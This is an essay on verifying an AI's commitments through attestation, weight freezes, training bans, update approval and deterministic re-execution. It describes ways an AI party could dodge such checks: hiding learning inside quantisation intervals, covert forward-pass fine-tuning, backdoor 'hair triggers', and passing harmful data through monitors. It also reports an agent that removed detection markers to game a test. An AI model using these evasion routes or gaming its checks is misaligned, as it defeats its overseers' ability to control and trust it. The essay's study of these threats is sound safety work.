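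A report also describes only the moment when the hardware signs it, whereas A wants assurance for a month. A gets part of that assurance if the program contains no instructions for changing the weights once they are loaded, because they will then stay the same for as long as it runs. B could still stop the program and start another, but A can make the replacement useless for some purposes. Suppose the program creates a secret key inside the protected region when it starts, and the signed report includes the matching public key. A could then refuse to open the connection between the two halves of the building unless the request was signed with the secret key, which a replacement would not have.

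This arrangement suits the small gatekeeper network to which B might delegate such decisions. B could still train a new version of itself elsewhere, since only hardware that blocks training could prevent that, but the new version could not pass itself off as the old one.

### Tying the weights to a test result

If B keeps its weights private for fear of being tricked, a hash of them alone is of little use to A. Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits, a three-step protocol, for a similar problem in which an AI company will not reveal its model, an auditor will not reveal its test questions, and the public wants to know that the model it uses is the one that passed.

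The first step is optional preparation. The company loads its full model into a protected region, where a program makes a smaller, quantised version and the hardware signs a statement linking the two versions' hashes.

To begin the audit, the company uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The program in the protected region decrypts both, runs the test, and publishes the score in a public log. A signed statement ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test.

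When someone later wants to use the model, a new protected region downloads that statement and loads the model. If the model's hash differs from the one in the statement, the program shuts down. If the hashes match, each answer comes with a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the user's prompt, the answer and the audit score. Every session starts with empty memory and no permanent storage, so one conversation can't influence the next.

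In the data centre, A could write a test full of opportunities for betrayal and have B take it without seeing the questions beforehand. If B passed, A could check, without seeing the weights, that each of B's later decisions came from the network that took the test.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, quantised to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, the model scored 51.4 per cent in the protected region, against 58.9 per cent for the unquantised model on an ordinary GPU. On a safety test, it gave toxic answers to 2.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 2.6 per cent for the unquantised model. The prototype was much slower, generating fewer than two tokens a second against about 200 on the ordinary GPU, mainly because its hardware could not protect a GPU.

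Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap in the knowledge scores to numerical precision and context size. The gap points to a weakness in the preparation step, because the protocol allows a company to test the quantised version and then serve the full one. The signature proves that one version came from the other, but the two don't always give the same answers. A should insist that the hash of the tested model be identical to the hash of the running one.

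A good score is also weak evidence against rare betrayals. A network that would betray A on one prompt in 10,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of answering 500 random prompts without a betrayal. And B could take many tests and show A only the ones it passed. Imamura raises this problem and recommends that whoever relies on the results specify the tests in advance.

Imamura extends the method to private software. One protected program builds the finished software from its source code and signs a statement that links the two, while another runs automated checks on the same source code and signs the results. The counterpart sees the hashes and the check results but not the code. This could help A check B's surrounding software, which B may be as reluctant to reveal as its weights. The automated checks would still have to be good enough to find whatever A feared.

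### What attestation costs

Estimates of the cost of protection range from almost nothing to a doubling, depending on the hardware and on how often the system produces a report. *Attestable Audits* gives one of the highest estimates. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on a GPU, $2.61 on an ordinary processor, and $5.80 on an ordinary processor with protection. Switching from the GPU to an ordinary processor therefore multiplied the cost by about 22, and adding protection multiplied it by another 2.2.

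Protected GPUs have since greatly reduced this overhead. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs with protection on and off. Protection hardly slowed the arithmetic, and nearly all the added time came from encrypted communication between chips. Sending one instruction to the GPU took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test, a program that sent about 181 instructions for each step of output took 2.4 times as long under protection. When the program bundled the instructions, the slowdown fell to 4 per cent.

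Those figures leave out attestation and start-up, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. *PAL\*M* (2026) provides some of the missing measurements for a system that attests to individual uses of a model. The overhead was large when the system produced a proof for a single prompt and much smaller when one proof covered a whole session.

| Source | What the system did | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
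| Asad and Grunseid | Ran a model on one B200 GPU, well configured | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Ran a large model on four or eight GPUs, well configured | about 1.5–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Ran models with standard, unadjusted software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Trained a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| *PAL\*M* | Produced one proof for a whole session | about 4–11% |
| *PAL\*M* | Produced a proof for a single prompt | 43–64% |
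| Jin and colleagues | Ran an agent and its safety filter in a protected region | 25–38% more waiting time |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Ran a small model on a protected ordinary processor | 2.2 times the price |

Jin and colleagues found that producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking one took 5 milliseconds, so A could ask for reports often. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation layer added no overhead to inference once the machine was in protected mode. Protected mode itself may still affect a busy server. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested two models on an older NVIDIA chip and found that the larger one reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protection was on.

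For B, losing a few per cent is minor compared with the gain from a deal that A trusts. With the payoffs used earlier, such a deal raises B's return from 1 to 3. If protection reduced that return by 3 per cent, B would lose 0.09.

### What A still has to trust

With attestation, instead of trusting B, A has to trust the company that made the chip to design the hardware correctly and keep its signing keys secret. If B obtained one of those keys, it could sign a report about any program, and every check in step 6 would pass. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several vendors so that each party can choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then expose the model and the test.

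Physical access is a bigger problem for A than for most users of this technology. A typical customer rents a protected machine from a cloud company, which risks its business if it is caught tampering. B's machines are in its own half of the building, where it could have weeks alone with them, and it has a great deal to gain from tampering. Encrypted memory makes tampering harder, but researchers have found ways around it. Imamura leaves physical attacks out of the analysis of the protocol but acknowledges that cheap ones exist and affect where a machine should be kept. A would be safer if the protected machine stood in a room that neither party could enter alone. A should also reject reports from hardware or software with known flaws, which it can do because each report identifies the versions in use.

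### Weights that move while the file stays the same

Suppose all of this works and the agreement says B's weights file must not change. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how B could comply with that wording and still learn.

Their method exploits quantisation. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, which are multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. Each stored value therefore stands for an interval of original values that round to it. For example, a weight stored as 0.25 might stand for anything from 0.20 to 0.30. If the server uses 0.28 instead of 0.25, the network computes something slightly different, but rounding the running weight still gives 0.25 and the same 4 bits as in the released file.

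Liu and colleagues train the position of each weight inside its interval:

running weight = stored value + room × t, where t is always between −1 and 1

The method sets aside 1 per cent of the interval's width at each end as a safety margin, and the room is the distance from the stored value to the nearer end of what remains. In the example, the usable interval is 0.201 to 0.299 and the room is 0.049. If training sets t to 0.6, the running weight is about 0.279, and if it sets t to −0.9, the weight is about 0.206. The formula cannot produce a value outside the interval, whatever the training data contain. The rounding has to use the scales from the released file, because recalculating them could change some of the stored values.

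A shift of this size in one weight would hardly matter, but the method shifts billions of them together. On published 4-bit versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, it wrote 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts into the running weights. Liu and colleagues had confirmed for six of these versions that the model did not already know the facts. On a test about obscure subjects, the updated models correctly answered 78 to 88 per cent of the questions that the originals got wrong. In the largest check, on a model with 27 billion weights, all 24 billion that the method could move rounded back to their stored values.

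The guarantee failed only twice, when a single weight out of 1.4 billion left its interval after six updates in a row. When Liu and colleagues removed the limit, as in ordinary training, between 0.2 and 11 per cent of the weights ended up outside their intervals. A single such weight would change the hash of the rounded file.

Liu and colleagues wanted a company to be able to teach a model something new while its safety reviews and certificates still referred to the same exact file. They write that the updated model "is a different function" from the released one, and they do not claim that tests of the released model apply to it. Their own measurements support this caution, since in one series of updates the score on a test of everyday reasoning fell by 8.2 points after the first update alone.

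The experiments wrote facts rather than goals, but Liu and colleagues see nothing in the method specific to facts and suggest that the same room could hold a change in behaviour. B could use it to learn that A's guard is weakest on Sundays, or perhaps to care less about its promise. The hash would still match if A asked to see the file, or if A asked B to round its running weights and hash the result. B could also subtract the update before a closer inspection, which would restore the released model exactly.

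### The object that a freeze must name

The update has to be somewhere, so A has a way to find it. For the 27-billion-weight model, it is a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 12.2 gigabytes for the model itself. A log of every file the machine opens would include it. The agreement also has to forbid such updates, because a clause that mentions only the stored model file doesn't cover them.

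A better clause would specify the loaded weights, at the precision the chips use and after all conversions and adapters have been applied. In the example, the running weight would have to be exactly 0.25, rather than any number that rounds to 0.25. The program in the protected region would hash the loaded weights instead of a rounded version.

Software can still keep the original weights in memory, compute the network's output from them, and then add the separately calculated effect of an adapter. Liu and colleagues train their updates this way. A hash of the weights in memory would match, though the network as a whole would behave differently. Steering vectors would go undetected for the same reason.

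The freeze therefore has to cover the program as well as the weights. B would promise that a program with a particular measurement runs the network, that it uses only weights with a particular hash, that nothing adds to the network's internal signals, and that neither the program nor the weights change while it runs. The promise should also cover the sampling settings, since the Claude cases show that changes outside the weights can alter a model's work. A can check each of these terms by reading the program once and then verifying its measurement in every report.

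Fixed instructions can go on the same list. Bicakci's design for a public agency that uses AI to assess grant applications records hashes of the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and each application, so that an auditor can tell what produced a score. The agency can fix everything except the applications before the first one arrives. B's standing instructions could be fixed the same way, but B also has to respond to events in the building, which a hash taken at the time of the agreement can't cover.

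## Bans on further training and rules for permitted updates

A freeze covers one file and the program that runs it. If only the frozen network can open the connection between the two halves of the building, A knows which network decides whether to open it. But B can still train a changed copy of itself on its other machines, which a ban on further training would forbid.

A would want a ban if it feared what a changed B could do without the connection, for example by drawing enough power to shut down A's machines. A ban is much harder to check than a freeze, though. To show that it is keeping a freeze, B has to produce a signed report about one machine, whereas for a ban it has to convince A that none of B's machines is training anything and that no machine elsewhere is training a copy of B's weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and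 colleagues on how states could check one another's compliance, lists this uneven burden of proof among the main challenges.

How closely A has to watch depends on how small a harmful update can be.

### What a small update can do

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. Its answers to questions unrelated to programming also changed. It began to say that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave violent or illegal advice to people who had asked harmless questions. On a selected set of these unrelated questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. The figure was about 50 per cent for the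 more capable GPT-4.1.

In the control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the intent the examples imply as well as from their content. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to confine its misbehaviour to the narrow task, but only with an extra penalty during training. They suggest that ordinary training tends to produce general misbehaviour because it fits the training examples better and survives disturbance better than the narrow kind.

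Learning by trial and error instead of from written examples would not make B safe. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often a changed B would break its word. They come from a handful of questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same score on the usual eight questions can misbehave in different ways. When Betley and colleagues trained models on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, the misalignment showed most strongly on test questions with the same layout as the training data. A could therefore easily miss a change in B if its questions were in a different format from the data that caused the change.

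Well-meant training can also weaken a model's safety, though usually less dramatically. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Training on randomly chosen examples raised the rate from 2.1 to 12.7 per cent for a Qwen model and from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent for a Llama model. The Qwen model's rate reached 18.4 per cent when they chose the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that push the weights to change most, and 5.8 per cent when they chose examples with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples were mostly questions with very short answers, which clash with a chat model's habit of answering at length, but a person reading them would have seen nothing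 wrong.

If an AI updates itself every week, the losses in safety may add up. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained an older Llama model on medicine, law, programming, finance and science in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. Its safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3 after the first subject, then to 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and 24.9. I would not rely on the exact figures.

The score averages three tests, including one of truthfulness. An average of 91.4 requires at least 74 on the truthfulness test, well above what other researchers have reported for this model. Still, Bach and colleagues also found a decline. In contrast, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that training on 100 ordinary examples barely changed a model's harm score, which was 1.01 before and 1.00 after. Small updates on harmless data often do no damage, but A cannot rely on that.

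In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to behave well at first but badly after a single further training step on 32 harmless examples. Their small Llama model responded safely to 95 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test before the step and to 9 per cent after it. An ordinary copy of the same model stayed at 97 per cent after the same step. The effect also occurred with fresh examples from the same collection, but it mostly disappeared when the step used mathematics problems.

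Bakman and colleagues also prove that no amount of testing from outside can rule out such a trap. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and the result by a second. Its output always equals its input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so no test of outputs can tell the two versions apart. Suppose both are then trained for one step, at a learning rate of 0.01, on an example where the input is 1 and the desired output is 2. Training changes each weight in proportion to the size of the other.

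| | Balanced network | Lopsided network |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 1 → 1.01 | 10 → 10.001 |
| Second weight | 1 → 1.01 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Output for an input of 1 | 1 → 1.02 | 1 → 2.00 |

The same step barely changes one network's output and doubles the other's. In a large network, a designer can use this freedom to choose which outputs will change. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such traps, but B or its owner could have a motive to build one before the inspection. A's best defence is to apply each proposed update to its copy of B's weights and test the result, though this works only for updates A knows about.

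### Enforcing a ban

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres. It would also need a shared data centre, which both sides have checked, to examine each side's records without revealing them. They assume that developers will learn to spread the training of large models over many sites, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

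A can start by accounting for B's computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of data, and inference takes about two. If A knows how many tokens B has processed for its customers, it can estimate how much work B's chips should have done and ask about the rest. The table estimates how much computation the updates described above would take, assuming 500 tokens per example and a chip that does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

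| Training run | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| One step on 32 examples, 3 billion weights (Bakman and colleagues) | 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> | under 1 second |
| Three passes over 3,000 examples, 7 billion weights (Bach and colleagues) | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 8 minutes |
| One pass over 6,000 examples, 32 billion weights (Betley and colleagues) | 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 24 minutes |
| A model at the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | 800 years |

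Suppose B has 1,000 chips and A can account for 99 per cent of their work. The remaining 1 per cent is 240 chip-hours a day, enough for 600 fine-tuning runs like the insecure-code one. Accounting can therefore stop B from secretly training a large new model, but it cannot realistically catch a fine-tune.

Inspecting a sample of chips can also miss small training runs. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, which inspectors could later compare with the owner's records. If inspectors checked 50 of an owner's 1,000 chips at random, they would almost certainly catch a run that used 500 chips, but would have only a one-in-20 chance of catching a run on a single chip.

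A could also look for physical signs of training. A model with 32 billion weights needs about 64 gigabytes of memory for inference, at two bytes per weight. Training all the weights in the usual way takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 512 gigabytes, because the program also stores the latest adjustments, their running averages and a more precise copy of the weights. Chips that train together must exchange their results after every step, so their network traffic and power use tend to rise and fall in a regular rhythm, whereas during inference they vary with customers' requests. Instruments outside the chips could detect this rhythm without revealing what B was working on.

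B could avoid most of these signs by training less conspicuously. It could train only an adapter, which needs little extra memory. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model made broadly misaligned with the smallest possible kind of adapter, which has about 20,000 numbers for one matrix in a model of 14 billion weights. B could also avoid the backward calculation that distinguishes ordinary training from inference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that nudges the weights in a random direction, runs the model, nudges them the opposite way, runs it again, and then moves the weights towards whichever gave the better result. This method uses no more memory than inference. It needs many more steps than ordinary training, but B could spread them over weeks and hide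 them among its customers' requests.

Chips that block training would be more effective than instruments that detect it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the main chip, that checks whether each job follows agreed rules. Harack and colleagues list licences for training a particular model as a possible mechanism. For A and B, the rule could let a chip run B's inference program freely but run a training program only with signatures from A, B and B's owner. Each licence would name the starting weights, data, settings and number of steps, and would expire after one use.

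On chips with this protection, even a one-second update would need A's consent. Without it, B would have to train on other hardware, but almost any computer can handle a small update. An ordinary processor 100 times slower than the chip in the table would finish the insecure-code run in 40 hours. The inference program must also be too restricted for B to train with it, because a program that can run arbitrary calculations can run training.

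The last approach is to make the weights themselves resist training. Bakman and colleagues cite a method by Tamirisa and colleagues that works like their own trap in reverse. During training, the program repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and rewards the model for staying safe afterwards. They add that Qi and colleagues later got round this and similar defences by adapting the attack. Resistance has lasted longer where the aim was to keep a model ignorant of a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about biological threats from a model's original training data, and the model then withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, 100 times as much data as in the insecure-code run in the table. But A is worried about what B wants, and nobody has shown that the same method can keep a model from acquiring a motive.

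A ban is therefore realistic for large training runs and, with new hardware, for fine-tuning on chips A can see. For small updates on other machines, A has to rely on the freeze, which at least keeps the changed copy from using the connection.

### Approving an update by its data

A total ban would also stop B from repairing its faults, so the parties may prefer to allow permitted updates, which are changes that pass a test or receive an approval set out in the agreement. The simplest rule is that both A and B must sign each update. If the agreement also lets B return to any earlier approved version without asking A, then A has less power to demand something in return for approving urgent repairs.

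A needs something to judge before it signs, and the training data is an attractive option because people can read data but can't read weights. AI developers already screen their data for this reason. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues), which tested how well such screening resists deliberate evasion. Claude had to write training examples that would misalign a small research model. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

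The game was deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. But the one-sidedness is realistic for A, because B would write or choose the data, could have a reason to deceive, and could practise against A's screen if it knew how the screen worked. If a harmful dataset had a 1 per cent chance of passing, B would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through in 100 attempts, but only a 3 per cent chance if A ended the arrangement after three attempts. A should therefore keep its screen private and limit the number of submissions.

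Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. *Safety Offset Learning* took harmless questions and answers and reworded only the questions, so that a cautious model would be more likely to refuse them. Before training, the model refused between 6 and 88 per cent of the reworded questions, depending on the version. Training on the helpful answers taught it to override its initial tendency to refuse, and the versions it had refused most often damaged its safety most. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless-looking examples like these are hard to keep out because filters look for toxic content.

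In the most extreme case, reading the training data gives no sign of the behaviour it will produce. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code to make a misaligned "teacher", then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the rest. About 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct and innocent-looking ones, about 8 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned.

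The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same or closely matched weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a small step towards imitating the teacher on any data will almost always move the student in the direction the teacher had moved. B could exploit this by secretly training a treacherous copy of itself, having the copy solve some harmless problems, and submitting the solutions for A's approval. A reviewer would see only correct arithmetic. The source of the data therefore matters as much as their content, and A could reasonably refuse any data written by B or by a relative of B. Readings from sensors that both parties can check would be much safer.

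A also has to know that B trained on the approved data and on nothing else. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit this when the customer may not see the weights. During training, the provider records the state of the network at regular points and commits to hashes of the records. The customer later picks sections of the run at random, and a protected region of the provider's machine recomputes them. If A checked 5 per cent of the sections, it would have a 92 per cent chance of catching B if B had tampered with 50 of them, but only a 5 per cent chance if B had tampered with one. A single extra step can matter, as with the hair-trigger models, so A would do better to repeat all of a short training run. The audit also covers only the run that B declared.

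### Re-inspecting after each change

A can inspect the updated network instead of reviewing the data that went into the update. This catches some harm that data review misses, including harm from training on a list of numbers. It also deals with the hair trigger if A tests the updated network before B starts to use it. A can learn little about the new version from even a thorough test of the old one.

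Re-inspection takes substantial resources, and the risk of missing a harmful change accumulates with each update. Suppose A starts 90 per cent confident in B, and each update carries a 2 per cent risk of a harmful change that A's inspection misses. After 10 updates, A's confidence falls to 74 per cent. After 50, it is just under one third, the threshold below which A would be better off with no deal, given the payoffs used earlier. An agreement that allows updates should therefore limit their number as well as their size.

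A should also compare each new version with the original inspected state. If every update may lower a safety score by 5 per cent relative to the version before it, ten updates can lower the score by 40 per cent without breaking the rule. Guo and colleagues avoid this by measuring how often the model refuses harmful requests after each round of training and comparing the result with the original rate. They also identify which directions of change in the weights affect safety and keep new training away from them. In their tests, the model kept 93 per cent of its safety score after three rounds, against about 48 per cent with ordinary training. But the method protects only the behaviour its examples measure, which here was mainly refusal, so protecting a promise to leave A's machines alone would require separate examples.

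B could make A's work easier by confining what it learns to a separate part. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning methods, describes designs that freeze the original weights and add a new module for each task. These designs preserve old abilities well, but the modules share less of what they learn. A could verify the frozen part by its hash, test the new module in combination with it, and have B remove the module if something went wrong. A small module can still change conduct a lot, as the adapter with 20,000 numbers shows, but its size does limit how much B can hide. Bakman and colleagues found that the number of secret responses an adapter could store until the next training step grew roughly in proportion to the adapter's size.

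### Proving that an update preserves the goal

A proof would be better than any test because it would cover situations that A never thought to try. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that must find a proof before it changes itself. One part of the program works on its current task while another searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, known facts about its surroundings, and a utility function, which scores how desirable outcomes are. The program makes a change when it finds a proof that doing so now would yield more expected utility than continuing to search.

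The program may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but each rewrite must be an improvement by the standards it had before the change. This keeps its goals from changing by accident. A would want a slightly different proof, one showing that the new B will keep the agreement.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty with this plan. Suppose B acts only when it can prove in a formal system T that the action is safe, and the action it is evaluating is to replace itself with B2, a more capable version that follows the same rule.

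1. B cannot list everything B2 will do, because B2 is meant to find actions that B would not have thought of. B needs a general argument that B2's actions will be safe.
2. B knows that B2 will act only if T proves the action safe.
3. To conclude that the action really is safe, B has to prove, within T, that whatever T proves about safety is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can already prove S itself.
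5. So if T vouched for all its own proofs about safety, it would also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

A sound B therefore cannot in this way approve a successor whose system is as strong as its own. It can approve a B2 that uses a weaker system, but B2's successor would need a still weaker one, so the chain of successors eventually ends.

This is less of a problem for A and B than it sounds, because an agreement that allows ten updates needs only ten steps down the chain. A can also check B2 from outside, using a stronger system than B2's. The problem is more serious for an AI that expects to keep improving itself indefinitely with nobody above it to check.

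Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that a careless fix can create the opposite fault. An agent that trusts its successors too easily may put off an important task forever, because each version expects the next to do it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced proof with a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, over time, comes to trust its own future judgements without running into Löb's theorem. However, the theory covers only belief, and the method takes far too much computation to use.

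The larger obstacle for present-day AIs is that nobody can state "B keeps the agreement" as a theorem about billions of weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave up on proof in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the changes that do well in tests. The language model inside it stays frozen. The agent's score on a standard test of software repair rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop making up results from tools it had not used, and it got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect made-up results. Anyone who relies on tests instead of proofs therefore has to prevent the AI from tampering with the tests.

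### Medical devices as a precedent

Regulators of medical devices already have rules for software that changes after they approve it. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input and don't change with use, from adaptive algorithms, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. Frozen weights alone would not make B locked in this sense, because rounding can change its output from one run to the next.

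Nearly all the AI devices the FDA had approved by then were locked, and manufacturers had to apply again to make a significant change. The FDA proposed that manufacturers could instead describe future changes and have them approved along with the device. An early example was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, which the FDA authorised with such a plan in February 2020. Congress wrote these plans, which the FDA calls predetermined change control plans, into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices two years later. The table shows what a plan must specify and what A and B might write under each heading.

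| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies | What A and B might agree |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | Each change, within the device's intended use | B may retrain one adapter that detects faults in the cooling system |
| Data | Where the data come from, and how test data stay separate from training data | Readings from sensors that A can check, and no text written by B or its relatives |
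| Retraining | What triggers it, and which parts of the model change | At most once a week, with a fixed adapter size and number of steps |
| Evaluation | The tests, and the results that the new version must achieve | A's private tests, with limits measured from the original inspected state |
| Release | How the update reaches users, and how the manufacturer monitors it | Signatures from both parties, and a return to the last approved version if a problem appears |
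| Impact | The benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together | A limit on the total number of updates |

The manufacturer may not release a new version that fails its tests, and generally has to go back to the FDA for a change that falls outside the plan. The plan thus settles most arguments before anyone has an urgent reason to win them. Settling them early would also reduce A's power to hold up repairs.

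Unlike A, the FDA can fine a manufacturer or take a product off the market. It also deals mostly with devices whose errors show up in a test of reasonable size, because a program that misreads scans will misread some in the test. B, by contrast, might pass every test of its cooling adapter and still betray A on the one day when betrayal benefits it. Such a plan can guard against bad updates in the areas the tests measure, and A should allow updates only in parts of B that have little influence on whether B keeps its promise.

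## Deterministic execution and checking an AI by running it again

If A holds a copy of B's weights, it can check B's work by running the copy on the input that B received and comparing the outputs. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require A to rely on B's chip maker. If B's execution is deterministic, any difference proves that B's system or its input was not what B declared. Ordinary servers are not deterministic, so honest runs can also produce mismatches, and B could hide a dishonest one among them.

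### Why the same input gives different outputs

Random sampling is the easiest cause to remove. A can reproduce B's random numbers if it knows the seed, and B doesn't use any at temperature zero.

Rounding causes more trouble. Chips often store a network's numbers in only 16 bits and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1:

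(65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The bracket in the second line should come to −65,503. But 16-bit numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds the result to −65,504 and the 1 disappears.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the order changes between runs mainly because the batch size changes. The batch size is the number of requests that the server processes together. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing, in which thousands of small units finish their work in an unpredictable order. That explanation is mostly wrong, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets the same bits every time.

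*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires the chip to add four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the chip has no other requests, it splits the job between two units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds the numbers from left to right. The result looks random to a customer, who can't see how busy the server is.

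Thinking Machines Lab ran the experiment mentioned earlier that produced 80 different outputs. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and the most common answer appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The lab then replaced the model's kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

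A rounding difference changes a token only when two candidates have nearly equal scores. But once one token differs, the model continues from a different context, and the rest of the answer can change. If each token had a 1-in-500 chance of changing, 18 per cent of answers would have diverged after 100 tokens and 86 per cent after 1,000. This especially affects reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

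In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues varied the batch size and the number and type of GPUs while keeping the temperature at zero. One small reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 per cent, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the reasoning models in that study diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which makes divergence rarer but does not rule it out.

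The effect on final answers is usually smaller. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that a model gave different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems when only the load on the server changed. If B reasons at length before it acts, a close decision about A's machines could still depend on how many customers B was serving at the time.

### What determinism costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the number of requests. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server that normally took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests took 55 seconds with these kernels, and 42 after the lab improved one of them. The two most widely used open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes, although vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as beta.

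These modes can be very slow, but newer methods get the same result with less slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server chooses different kernels for different batch sizes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice in advance. Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels and pad every batch to the same size with dummy requests, which works well on a busy server but wastes computation on a quiet one. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text at full speed, then checks it with a slower fixed procedure and discards any tokens that differ.

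| Source | Method | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | First batch-invariant kernels | 1.6–2.1 times the total time |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67–10.3 times the time per token |
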